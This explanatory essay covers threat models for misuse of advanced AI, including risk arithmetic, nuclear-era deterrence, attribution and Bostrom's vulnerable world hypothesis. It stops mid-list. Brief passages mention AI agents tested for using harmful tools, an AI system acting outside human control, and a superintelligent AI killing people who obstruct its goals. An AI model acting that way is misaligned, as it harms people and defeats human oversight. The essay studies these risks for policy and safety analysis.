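# The motives of people and states who might misuse advanced AI, and whether they would accept catastrophic costs

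## How a threat model describes an attacker

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what aims and means, and against what target. Terrorism analysts have long used such descriptions, and people who assess AI risks have adopted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The risk-management practices it lists include threat modeling, tests for dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

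An "actor" is any person, group, company or state that might misuse an AI system. Much of the disagreement about actors is over how much harm to themselves they would accept. An attack large enough to threaten a whole country could provoke devastating retaliation, or harm the attacker along with everyone else. If these risks would deter nearly everyone, a threat model can leave out many people who have the means to do harm, but otherwise leaving them out is a serious mistake.

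Threat models have fairly standard headings. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents use harmful tools when given the chance, specifies an actor, the actor's goals, the actor's capabilities and the assets under protection. The actor here is the AI agent itself, and the designers assume that it has no malice and wants to finish its task. With a human attacker, analysts have to estimate the goals from evidence instead, and the evidence is often poor.

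### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts commonly divide risk into three parts. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a study of how the US government should share out counterterrorism money among cities, defines each part so that it can carry a number. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a given target, in a given way, within a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage once it occurs. Consequence is the amount of damage to expect from an attack that succeeds. Risk is the product of the three:

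Risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | attack that does damage)

P stands for probability, E for expected value, and the vertical bar reads "given."

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010), in its *Risk Lexicon*, works through an example of the first two terms. There is a 5 percent chance that an adversary attempts an attack. Guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and security equipment fails with probability 0.3, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. Suppose, to complete the sum with an invented figure, that a success would kill 1,000 people. The risk is 1.5 expected deaths. (A version of the same product that counts attempts, and so suits a large population of possible attackers, gives expected harm.)

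Motive affects this calculation through the 5 percent. If the true figure is 10 percent, the risk doubles, just as it would if the guards failed twice as often as assumed. Errors about motive are harder to avoid because engineers can study how a building or a machine fails under attack, while estimates of terrorists' goals, motives and capabilities rest on intelligence, history and expert judgment. RAND considers these estimates probably the greatest source of uncertainty in the analysis.

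Such an estimate went wrong in 2009. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recounts that US analysts failed to recognize that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula intended to attack the United States itself. The group then tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day. Indicators had been available, and one expert cited in the review attributes the failure to how analysts interpreted and weighted them.

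The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which applies the scheme to AI, cautions that it is a heuristic rather than a literal equation, partly because attackers adapt. Unlike a flood, a person who meets a new obstacle may wait, pick a different target, find more resources or change the plan. DHS calls all of these "threat shifting." Better defenses therefore affect who attempts an attack and where, as well as the vulnerability term, so the three numbers are not independent.

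### Intent, capability and willingness

In RAND's sense, a threat requires both intent and capability, so someone who wants to destroy a city but has no means of doing it poses no threat. DHS uses the broader word "adversary" for an actor who may have the intent without the capability. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* also considers access to the chosen target. It finds that large, geographically concentrated groups have had the intent and capability for very harmful attacks, while scattered radicalized individuals may have better access but less capability and commitment.

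AI most obviously changes an attacker's capability. This change is called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. Capability can be graded in levels. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes actors who might misuse advanced models by six attributes, and its scale of technical ability runs from people who can only type prompts to people who can alter a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

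Intent is harder to grade, partly because the word has two meanings. The DHS lexicon defines it as a desire to carry out a type of attack, but adds that it often refers to the likelihood that an adversary will go through with one. The two differ because a person can have the desire for years and never act on it.

Writers on AI governance have proposed a division that keeps the two apart. They judge how dangerous an actor is by three factors:

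- preferences, meaning what the actor wants and how much closer to catastrophe the world would be if they got it;
- willingness to act on those preferences, especially by extreme methods;
- power, meaning the money, skilled people and AI systems at the actor's disposal.

A wish for human extinction is the clearest example of a dangerous preference, but a government that wants to win a war, or a party that wants too badly to win an election, may also raise the chance of catastrophe in pursuing its goal. An attacker's power is the factor most likely to change suddenly. A small extremist group might find a rich backer or steal a capable AI system and become far more dangerous without any change in its aims or resolve.

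*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) uses a thought experiment to weigh the first two factors against the third. In one world, there are many weapons able to destroy civilization and virtually every citizen has access to them, but the people are peaceful. The other world has a single such weapon, within reach of a quarter of the population, and its people are psychopaths. The second world would look safer to someone who knew only about the weapons and who could reach them, so an inventory of weapons is not enough to judge which world is safer. The example does not show how anyone would find out which sort of population they live among, and real populations are mixed.

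### What counts as a catastrophic cost

An actor's willingness to misuse AI depends partly on the consequences they would face, which some threat models record. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden tampering in AI systems, includes a column for what would happen to each actor if caught: diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a nation state, criminal prosecution for an insider, and military retaliation or prosecution for a terrorist. The column is useful, but it doesn't show how likely each actor is to be caught. An insider who feels certain of never being caught has little reason to fear prosecution, however long the sentence.

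A catastrophic cost is a loss to the actor as great as their own death, the fall of their regime, or the ruin of their country or of humanity. Sanctions and prison are serious but smaller penalties, which many actors could survive. One catastrophic loss can occur without the others, and an actor who would accept one may try hard to avoid another.

Torres counts people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die, such as some school shooters, among the possible agents of catastrophe. A threat to their lives is unlikely to deter them, because they have already accepted death. People who die for a cause usually want it to survive them, so the ruin of their group could defeat the purpose of their sacrifice. A ruler's losses can also differ from the country's, since a ruler may fall from power while the country carries on much as before, or stay in power over a country in ruins.

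Torres argues that most terrorists and most states would be unlikely to cause a global catastrophe on purpose. Nationalist, separatist and Marxist programs all depend on people surviving. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by dismantling global society, and a North Korean government bent on expansion would struggle to control large territories during a worldwide famine.

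A few outlooks could make human extinction a goal. Negative utilitarianism holds that we should minimize suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to call for destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. Torres also mentions fanatics who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. An actor who wants omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, would count everyone's death as a benefit of the attack, so a warning that it would kill everybody is more likely to encourage them than deter them.

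### A rule for when an actor tries

A little arithmetic helps to keep these cases apart. The rule that follows is a device for exposition. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, and it makes no claim that attackers sit down and do the sum. An actor tries if

pB > qC + k

Here p is the actor's estimate of their chance of success, and B is the value they put on success. Their estimate of the chance of suffering the catastrophic cost is q, the size of that cost to them is C, and the ordinary cost of the attempt, such as money and effort, is k. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters. Throughout, p = 0.5, C = 1,000 and k = 1, while B and q vary.

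| Actor | B | q | pB | qC + k | Tries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained by the cost | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 101 | No |
| Expects to escape the cost | 10 | 0.001 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Accepts the cost | 1,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 101 | Yes |

The restrained actor and the actor who expects to escape want the same thing equally, and the catastrophe would be equally bad for both. They differ only in whether they believe it will happen to them. The actor who accepts the catastrophe has the same beliefs about the danger as the restrained actor, but goes ahead because they value success a hundred times as much.

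An observer sees the same act in both of the lower rows. Even if the attacker died, the observer could not tell which row applied, because q is a belief, which can be mistaken. Someone who wrongly thought the chance of dying was one in a thousand leaves the same evidence as someone who knew the odds and attacked anyway.

The actor in the bottom row accepts a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, so the label needs a qualification. Accepting catastrophe in the full sense means acting while believing it will probably follow, which takes a stronger motive. At q = 0.9, the right-hand side is 901, so B would have to exceed 1,802.

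The difference affects how easily each actor can be deterred. DHS distinguishes deterrents that threaten punishment from those that lower an adversary's confidence of success. Strategists call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. In the rule, punishment works by raising q or C, and denial by lowering p. The actor who expects to escape gives up once q rises above 0.004, so even a modest prospect of being identified and destroyed in return would be enough. The actor who accepts the cost, with B at 1,000, must believe that the catastrophe is almost as likely as not (q = 0.499) before the threat stops them. Denial also affects the two differently. If better safeguards cut p to 0.15, the actor who expects to escape doesn't attack, because the expected gain is 1.5 and the expected cost is 2. The one who accepts the cost still tries, with an expected gain of 150 against an expected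 cost of 101.

The rule simplifies how people decide. *Danger Zone* makes a similar criticism of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Game-theory models often assume full rationality and complete information, while attackers work under uncertainty. Attackers may misjudge p as badly as q, or act in a rage without weighing either. In a state or organization, the official who gives the order may not be the one who would suffer the consequences, so a single B or C for "the state" may hide differences in what individuals stand to lose. The Federation of American Scientists warns against assuming a small number of rational, unitary state adversaries, because actors differ so much in their incentives, time horizons and accountability.

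### Four positions on motive

Views about who would misuse advanced AI differ mainly in which of these quantities they treat as decisive. One view is that what attackers stand to lose restrains them, because for nearly everyone able to do enormous harm, the expected loss outweighs anything they could gain. Another is that some attackers would accept any loss, including the people the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at great loss to themselves. A third is that the dangerous actors are those who expect, rightly or wrongly, to escape the losses, and so need no extraordinary motive. A fourth is that safeguards should depend on what an actor could do and leave out motive, because nobody can estimate motive reliably.

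## The case that attackers are restrained by what they stand to lose

The idea that fear of loss restrains the most dangerous actors comes mainly from nuclear strategy. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan while each had thousands of them. Proponents take this as a sign that leaders will accept serious failures before they risk their own destruction. Luck or moral revulsion could also explain the record, so proponents must also explain how a threat affects the person who receives it.

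### What makes a threat work

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made an early version of this argument in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He wrote that armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars and would now have to exist chiefly to prevent them. Aggressors who expected retaliation would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing their own. Safety therefore depended on a force that could still strike back after an attack. Brodie added that the aggressor had only to believe there was a good chance of retaliation, not that it was certain.

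The size of the loss explains why. In the earlier example, the actor who valued success at 10 and stood to lose 1,000 gave up once the chance of catastrophe passed 0.4 percent. A threat of ruin can therefore outweigh any ordinary gain even when the threat is quite unreliable. This is the best argument for the restraint view, but it assumes that people take small chances of disaster seriously, which they often don't.

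*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, treats deterrence as a way to influence someone's choice by changing what they expect to follow from it. They have to receive the threat, understand what would trigger it, and believe it. Getting them to believe it is harder than the other two. Retaliating after a nuclear attack, for example, would not bring back the destroyed cities and might provoke further strikes, so a government with good reason to make the threat could still have good reason not to carry it out.

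One remedy is to make backing down difficult. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling discusses the American garrison in West Berlin. It was far too small to stop a Soviet assault, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. A government can also take steps that raise the risk of a nuclear war starting by accident, even if nobody would believe a threat to start one on purpose. Other strategists looked for smaller strikes, known as limited nuclear options, that a president might plausibly order.

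A threat also needs a promise. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" has no force unless the other person believes that stopping will save them. *Deterring Terrorism*, by the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), defines deterrence as a threat combined with an offer of something better if the other side holds back. In its Cold War example, extra nuclear weapons could weaken a deterrent, even though they add to the threat, because they might tempt their owner to strike first. The enemy would then have less reason to trust the offer and more reason to attack before that happened.

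The promise can go into the rule for when an actor tries. Let r be the actor's estimate of the chance of suffering the catastrophe if they do nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −rC, and attacking has an expected value of pB − qC − k. Attacking looks better if

pB > (q − r)C + k

The simpler rule is the case where r is zero. The threat of destruction restrains an actor only to the extent that attacking makes destruction more likely. If leaders put the chance of their own destruction at 90 percent whether or not they attack, then q − r = 0 and no such threat will restrain them.

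A defender who relies on denial, which the strategist Glenn Snyder distinguished from punishment in 1961, doesn't have to find the attacker afterwards or prove a willingness to retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva count refusing to make concessions as a form of denial, because an attack can do the intended damage and still win the attacker nothing.

### Terrorists and their audiences

Few terrorist groups have cities to lose, but Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, argued that their own aims restrained them. In 1975, he told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975) argued that terrorists' power came from fear and publicity, and that almost any act connected with the word "nuclear" would produce plenty of both. *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (Jenkins, 1976)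 added that killing on a huge scale could alienate the population whose support a group wanted.

*The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977), a speech, gives the fullest version of the argument. Jenkins argued that terrorists had not done all they could with conventional weapons, which suggests that more than a lack of means held them back. The United States had recorded 288 threats or incidents of violence at nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975, of which 240 were bomb threats. Jenkins knew of no group anywhere that had tried to obtain material for a nuclear bomb.

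He also doubted that a stolen or homemade bomb would be much use for blackmail. To change a government's policy permanently, a group would have to keep up the threat, and the risk of discovery or betrayal would grow over time. If the group demanded a homeland and got one, its victims would have a population to retaliate against. Organized criminals had similar reasons for caution, because they depended on governments tolerating them, or at least not making it a priority to destroy them, and stealing bomb material could cause a national emergency.

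This left what Jenkins called psychotic individuals, a few of whom might use a nuclear weapon if they had one. They were also the people furthest from getting one, and would need a huge jump in ability or a change in their surroundings that made the task much easier. The restraint view depends heavily on this pattern, in which the people with no reason to hold back lack the means to attack. AI uplift, if large enough, could break the pattern by making the task much easier for them. Even in 1977, Jenkins did not treat the pattern as a guarantee. He called himself a "prudent agnostic" and recommended heavy security.

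Jenkins later thought that much of terrorists' restraint had gone. In RAND's *The New Age of Terrorism*, he wrote that long and brutal conflicts had driven the more squeamish members out of terrorist groups. He added that terrorism had become so common that attackers had to kill more people to make headlines, and that religious fanaticism and ethnic hatred had displaced political programs. Bruce Hoffman, whom Miller describes in *Catastrophe Update* as Jenkins's protégé, had challenged Jenkins's maxim in the 1990s by pointing to religious terrorism. The sect Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo soon gave him a prominent example.

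The change weakens the general claim about terrorists more than the claim about nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins still considered the danger of nuclear terrorism overblown, while John Lauder, a former head of nonproliferation at the CIA, thought it was growing. But the history shows that a group's restraint can wear away over a couple of decades, so an analyst who observed it once has to keep checking that it still holds.

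### Threatening the cause instead of the person

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that threats may deter a suicide attack even if the bomber seems impossible to deter, because the bomber is only one member of an organization. A large attack also requires financiers, people who arrange travel and supplies, and sometimes a sponsoring government. Many of these people are less committed than the bomber and easier to find.

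A threat can also work better early in an attacker's preparations, when success is still doubtful. Just before the attack, the actor in the earlier table who accepts the cost has an even chance of success, and the expected gain of 500 exceeds the expected cost of 101. Before preparations begin, the same actor may see only a 5 percent chance of success. The expected gain is then 50, and the same threat is enough to stop them from starting.

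Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring a group's most committed members by threatening the cause itself. Most groups care more about a local conflict than about a distant enemy. A powerful state can therefore stay out of a group's local struggle as long as the group takes no part in attacks on that state, and back the group's opponents if it does. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend this approach toward the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, to keep it from working with al-Qaeda.

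One of Trager and Zagorcheva's main examples is a bargain between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. In 1996, an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 Lebanese northward but did not stop Hezbollah's rockets. The US secretary of state then brokered an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon, but Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. In July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah fighters raided across the border, and a month of war followed. The case supports the claim that threats can restrain a committed group for years, though the agreement did not bring a lasting peace.

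Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence fails against a group that would run any risk and whose goals are directly opposed to the defender's. They thought only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description from the American point of view. Such a group might pause its attacks to prepare a larger one, and a government could easily mistake the pause for restraint.

### Why a state would not hand over its bombs

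A group that can't make a nuclear weapon might hope to get one from a friendly government. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no government would agree. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly. Using terrorists makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to remain anonymous, so the argument depends on how likely investigators are to trace the attack.

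There have been no nuclear terrorist attacks to study, so Lieber and Press used conventional ones. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reports that investigators traced 73 percent of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) gives a figure of 36 out of 37 for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Across attacks of all sizes, the figure was only 40 to 45 percent, according to *Article Review 25* (Leah, 2013), a largely favorable assessment of their work. Governments put more effort into finding out who carried out an attack when it kills more people.

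Tracing the group would then lead to the sponsor. A government would entrust its survival only to a group it had worked with for years, and other governments would know about that relationship. Most terrorist groups have one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

The 36 out of 37 figure is impressive, but it comes from attacks in which no state's survival depended on secrecy. A reader of the authors' summary asked how many of the attributions relied on the groups' own admissions, which a secret sponsor would never make. Press had already noted that the United States firmly attributed the September 11, 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

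The argument can hold even at a much lower rate. Suppose a sponsor sees only a 40 percent chance that investigators will trace the attack and a 50 percent chance that the victim will then destroy the regime. The chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With p at 0.5, C at 1,000 and k at 1, the sponsor goes ahead only if B exceeds 402, about forty times the value the restrained actor puts on success. These values are invented, but they show why the argument is strong for an ordinary, self-interested government.

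Another reader suggested that a state might blame the attack on a rogue faction in its own security services. Press answered by imagining an Iranian adviser who proposes this plan to the supreme leader. The plan would depend on the mercy of enemies who had just lost two cities, and Press predicted that the adviser would be hanged. He conceded that a rogue commander could get a bomb if a regime collapsed, which would be a different danger from a state deliberately handing one over.

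Threats can reduce the risks of theft and carelessness only indirectly, by giving governments a stronger reason to guard their weapons and material. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* points out that a weapon could leak from one of the nine nuclear-armed states, or material from one of the 26 states with weapons-grade stocks in civilian hands. Leah mentions the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad, to show that a supplier may be an individual.

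### Carrying deterrence over to AI

Recent proposals to apply deterrence to AI mainly aim to keep hostile states from attacking the systems themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, who rated a national deterrence strategy for the United States among their ten most important priorities. Foreign governments may expect little punishment for stealing a model's weights or sabotaging a data center, because the United States has never declared how it would respond. Its position is even less clear because private companies own most of the targets.

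The proposed strategy has two parts. A largely classified document would guide officials on how to respond to different acts, such as theft, sabotage or coercion of staff. A short public statement would warn other governments while leaving the exact response vague. The public statement faces Schelling's problem of credibility, since a precise commitment could force the United States into an escalation it doesn't want, and a vague one may convince nobody. Gekker and colleagues also worry that naming certain AI systems as vital would show adversaries what to attack.

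The responses the authors mention include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. These are far from catastrophic, so the small chance of punishment that can be enough in nuclear deterrence is not enough here. If C is 20 instead of 1,000, with the other values the same, an actor who values success at 10 gives up only when the chance of punishment passes 20 percent. Defenders then have to be much more reliable at identifying attackers and following through on punishment. The authors recognize this and aim to reduce the frequency and severity of attacks rather than prevent them all. Other writers propose threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, which is a different use of deterrence with much higher stakes.

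Such a strategy would also do little to deter someone who misuses an AI model they can already reach, though it could help indirectly by keeping stolen models away from people with less to lose. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, are more doubtful about deterring direct misuse. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence may remain workable in some situations and fail in others. For example, AI might help an attacker find a way to stop the United States from retaliating at all. They suggest preparing many different means of response, but warn that this could start an arms race.

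### When investigators cannot tell who did it

Nuclear attacks are relatively easy to trace because satellites can detect missile launches and scientists can analyze the remains of a bomb. Generous and colleagues fear that AI will make other weapons more important. A biological attack may go unnoticed until long after the release, a sophisticated cyberattack may leave few clues, and AI-generated disinformation could lead investigators to blame the wrong country.

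Responding to a similar worry about nuclear forensics, Lieber and Press argued that investigators rely mostly on other sources, including intercepted calls, informants, tips from allies and ordinary detective work. The policy brief adds that officials who complain publicly about poor attribution weaken deterrence by encouraging enemies to think they can stay hidden. Gekker and colleagues likewise find that the US government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation. It has more trouble producing proof that the public and other governments will accept.

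This answers only part of the objection. Lieber and Press could assume a short list of suspects because few states have nuclear material. If AI enabled a small group to build a dangerous weapon without a state's help, investigators would have neither a short list nor a trail from the group to a sponsor. They might still find the culprits, but the rate at which past terrorist attacks were traced would be a poor guide to how often they would succeed.

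Uncertainty also affects what a government can sensibly threaten. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice* (2007) recommends better attribution but an ambiguous policy on retaliation, because nobody can be sure that the evidence after an anonymous nuclear attack would justify retaliation. A threat to destroy a country on weak evidence is hard to believe, and carrying it out against the wrong country would itself be a catastrophe.

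### Attackers with nowhere to retaliate against

Even a government that knows who attacked it may have no territory to strike, but Trager and Zagorcheva argue that this matters less than it seems. Many groups have bases, and states have found members of scattered groups when they made it a priority. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding its members, by aiding the government the group is fighting or restricting the group's fundraising.

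The state has to be willing to carry out its threat. Between 1983 and 1998, the United States faced about 2,400 terrorist incidents and retaliated militarily three times. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Osama bin Laden may have taken this record and the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia as signs of a lack of resolve. They propose that a state with many groups to deter promise to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each group has a reason to be less violent than the others.

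That could work with several organized groups that follow each other's behavior. It is hard to see how it would work with thousands of people using AI models at home, who have no local war to lose, no sponsors and no knowledge of one another. Ordinary criminal punishment can deter many of them, and denial can stop others, but threatening a political cause can't deter someone who doesn't have one. Generous and colleagues say they have found no satisfactory answer to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to very many people. They also raise the possibility of an AI system acting outside human control, which might not respond to threats at all.

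Even when attackers are well hidden, a state could threaten to punish their families or home communities, but Trager and Zagorcheva set this option aside and warn that it often rallies support for the attackers. Fisher (2007) argues more broadly in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that deterring terrorists effectively would require policies that conflict with democratic values. A government that rejects such policies, as it should, can make fewer threats than the theory assumes.

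### Leaders who think they are already losing

Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in December 1941 knowing that American industry was far larger than their own. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China, and that summer it had frozen Japanese assets and cut off oil. Japan had oil reserves for roughly two years. Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared the country to a patient who would decline without surgery but might survive a dangerous operation. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate.

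The rule that includes r describes their reasoning quite well. They put the chance of disaster after an attack very high, but they thought that giving way would also end in disaster, so the threat of defeat added little. They could have reasoned this way without placing an extraordinary value on winning. Boyd, in *The Intangible Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, quotes the scholar George Perkovich making a similar point about nuclear weapons, that a state weighs the harm of using them against the harm of not using them.

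A defender of the restraint view can answer that the United States made its threat clear but did not offer Japan an acceptable alternative, and that leaders will usually hold back if they can see a tolerable future in doing so. This is a fair reply, and it gives governments a practical reason not to corner an enemy who has terrible weapons. But the offer that would have satisfied Tokyo might have left much of China under Japanese occupation. Sometimes the only offer that would restrain an aggressor is one that nobody should make. Trager and Zagorcheva add that a concession to one group may encourage others to demand the same.

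### Castro's letter

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He urged that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He wrote that an invasion would be the moment to remove the danger forever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike and replied that it would have started a world war. On October 31, Castro wrote back that he had meant a response to an invasion, not a surprise attack in the middle of the crisis. He added that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them.

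Castro's letter is evidence against the view that national leaders always avoid ruin. But he already expected an invasion, so he resembled Japan's leaders more than someone who wanted destruction for its own sake. The condition in his letter was never met, and a letter written under such pressure doesn't prove what he would have done if he had controlled the weapons himself. Khrushchev, who did control them, had much more to lose by using them and chose to withdraw them.

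That last fact supports the restraint view only while cautious people control the weapons. A group of allies or a divided government may include someone with Castro's outlook, and its behavior depends on who can act without the others' consent. If AI let many more leaders and groups cause comparable destruction, fewer of them would need the consent of someone as cautious as Khrushchev.

### When the restraint view holds

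The view is strongest for actors who have something to lose that their opponents can threaten, and who expect a better future if they don't attack. They must also think discovery and punishment are reasonably likely, though a small chance may be enough if the penalty is catastrophic. The person who can order the attack has to care about the loss. A president who expects to die in the resulting destruction has more reason to hold back than an officer who expects to be abroad.

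Established governments in peacetime usually meet these conditions. So do many companies and criminal organizations, at least where the danger to themselves is obvious. This can change quickly, for example if a government is losing a war or believes that a rival is about to destroy it. Analysts who assume restraint therefore need to estimate what the actor fears will happen if they do nothing, and revise that estimate during a crisis. A lone attacker who wants to die, or a group hoping to end the world, may have nothing the defender can threaten, so the defender has to rely on making the attack fail.

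## The case that some attackers will accept any cost

In a population of billions, even a very rare kind of person is numerous. People who hold the second position on motive can therefore agree that fear of loss restrains almost everybody, including most terrorists and governments. They claim only that no threat will stop a few people, and that those few could be enough if the means of mass destruction became cheap and simple.

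In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s discover how to make one from everyday materials. Governments try to suppress the discovery, but other scientists repeat it and somebody publishes it. He expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and the merely curious would then destroy many cities.

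Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have diverse motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort, but some, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

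Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen points out that dangerous weapons usually come from a search guided by better understanding, and seldom from chance, so the fact that nobody has yet stumbled on an easy way to cause catastrophe is weak evidence for the friendly view. He adds that whether the world is vulnerable depends on its current state as well as on physics. For example, whether a disease can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity, which suggests that better defenses could make a vulnerable world safer.

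### When destruction becomes easy

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. A technology creates what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that, given limited policing and global governance, these actors make devastation extremely likely. If a single attack can do more harm, the vulnerability can exist even if the attack is harder to carry out.

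He illustrates this with a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they produced one small nuclear bomb, most of the world's cities would probably survive, although well-funded terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. If the same effort could produce a biological weapon able to kill billions, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. If instead one person could easily destroy a city, hundreds of people might each do so, without needing to cooperate or even know about each other.

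Bostrom thinks that deterring potential attackers makes good sense but cannot be enough against a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch everyone responsible. If one person in 10,000 were tempted to attack and the threat of punishment stopped 99 percent of them, that would still leave one person in a million, or about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

The danger those people pose depends on how many of them have the means to attack. Bostrom writes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it, it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to have that ability. AI uplift could turn the handful into millions, which would make the same rare motive a serious danger.

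### The arithmetic of large numbers

Let f be the share of people who would carry out an attack if they could, and N the number of people with the skill. The chance that at least one skilled person would act is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose f, the fraction of skilled people who would act, is one in a million. With 30,000 skilled people, the expected number who would act is 0.03, and the chance that there is at least one is about 3 percent. If the number of skilled people grows to 3 million and people's motives don't change, the expected number rises to 3 and the chance to about 95 percent.

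The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and so are the two figures for skilled people. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, but he offers no data for this. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Share who would act | 30,000 skilled people | 3 million skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 95% |
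| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 3% |

If the true rate is a hundred times lower than assumed, 3 million skilled people are no more dangerous than 30,000 seemed to be. The argument is convincing that such people exist somewhere among 8 billion, but much less so about how many of them could do the damage.

The formula also assumes that intent and skill are independent, so that a trained specialist is as likely to want mass destruction as anyone else. If specialists are only a tenth as likely to want it, the estimate falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which could make the estimate too low. Bostrom expects that after one attack of this kind the idea would be in everybody's mind, so f might rise just when defenders were least prepared.

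An attempt can also fail. If each of the three expected attackers had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 26 percent. Defenders can therefore lower the risk even if they can't change anyone's mind.

Bostrom's examples of motives are broader than his definition of the residual. Besides ideological hatred, revenge and delusion, he mentions extortion and curiosity. An extortionist wants to survive to collect the money, and a curious person may not have considered the consequences, so threats might deter some of these people. He compares their motives to those of malicious hackers, who have shut down city services for ransom and attacked computers for political reasons or out of curiosity. But he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer, so we can infer little about the size of the residual from the number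 of hackers.

### Who would press a doomsday button

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who might belong to this small group by imagining a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Someone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of placing little value on their own survival, and omnicidal, wanting everyone else to die. Most terrorists and states do not meet the first condition.

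Torres describes five types of agent that might cause a catastrophe on purpose:

- a superintelligent AI, which might kill people simply because they were in the way of some other goal;
- idiosyncratic actors, who have private grievances or delusions;
- ecoterrorists, who want to save the natural world from humanity or from industry;
- religious terrorists, especially those who believe they are fighting the last battle in history;
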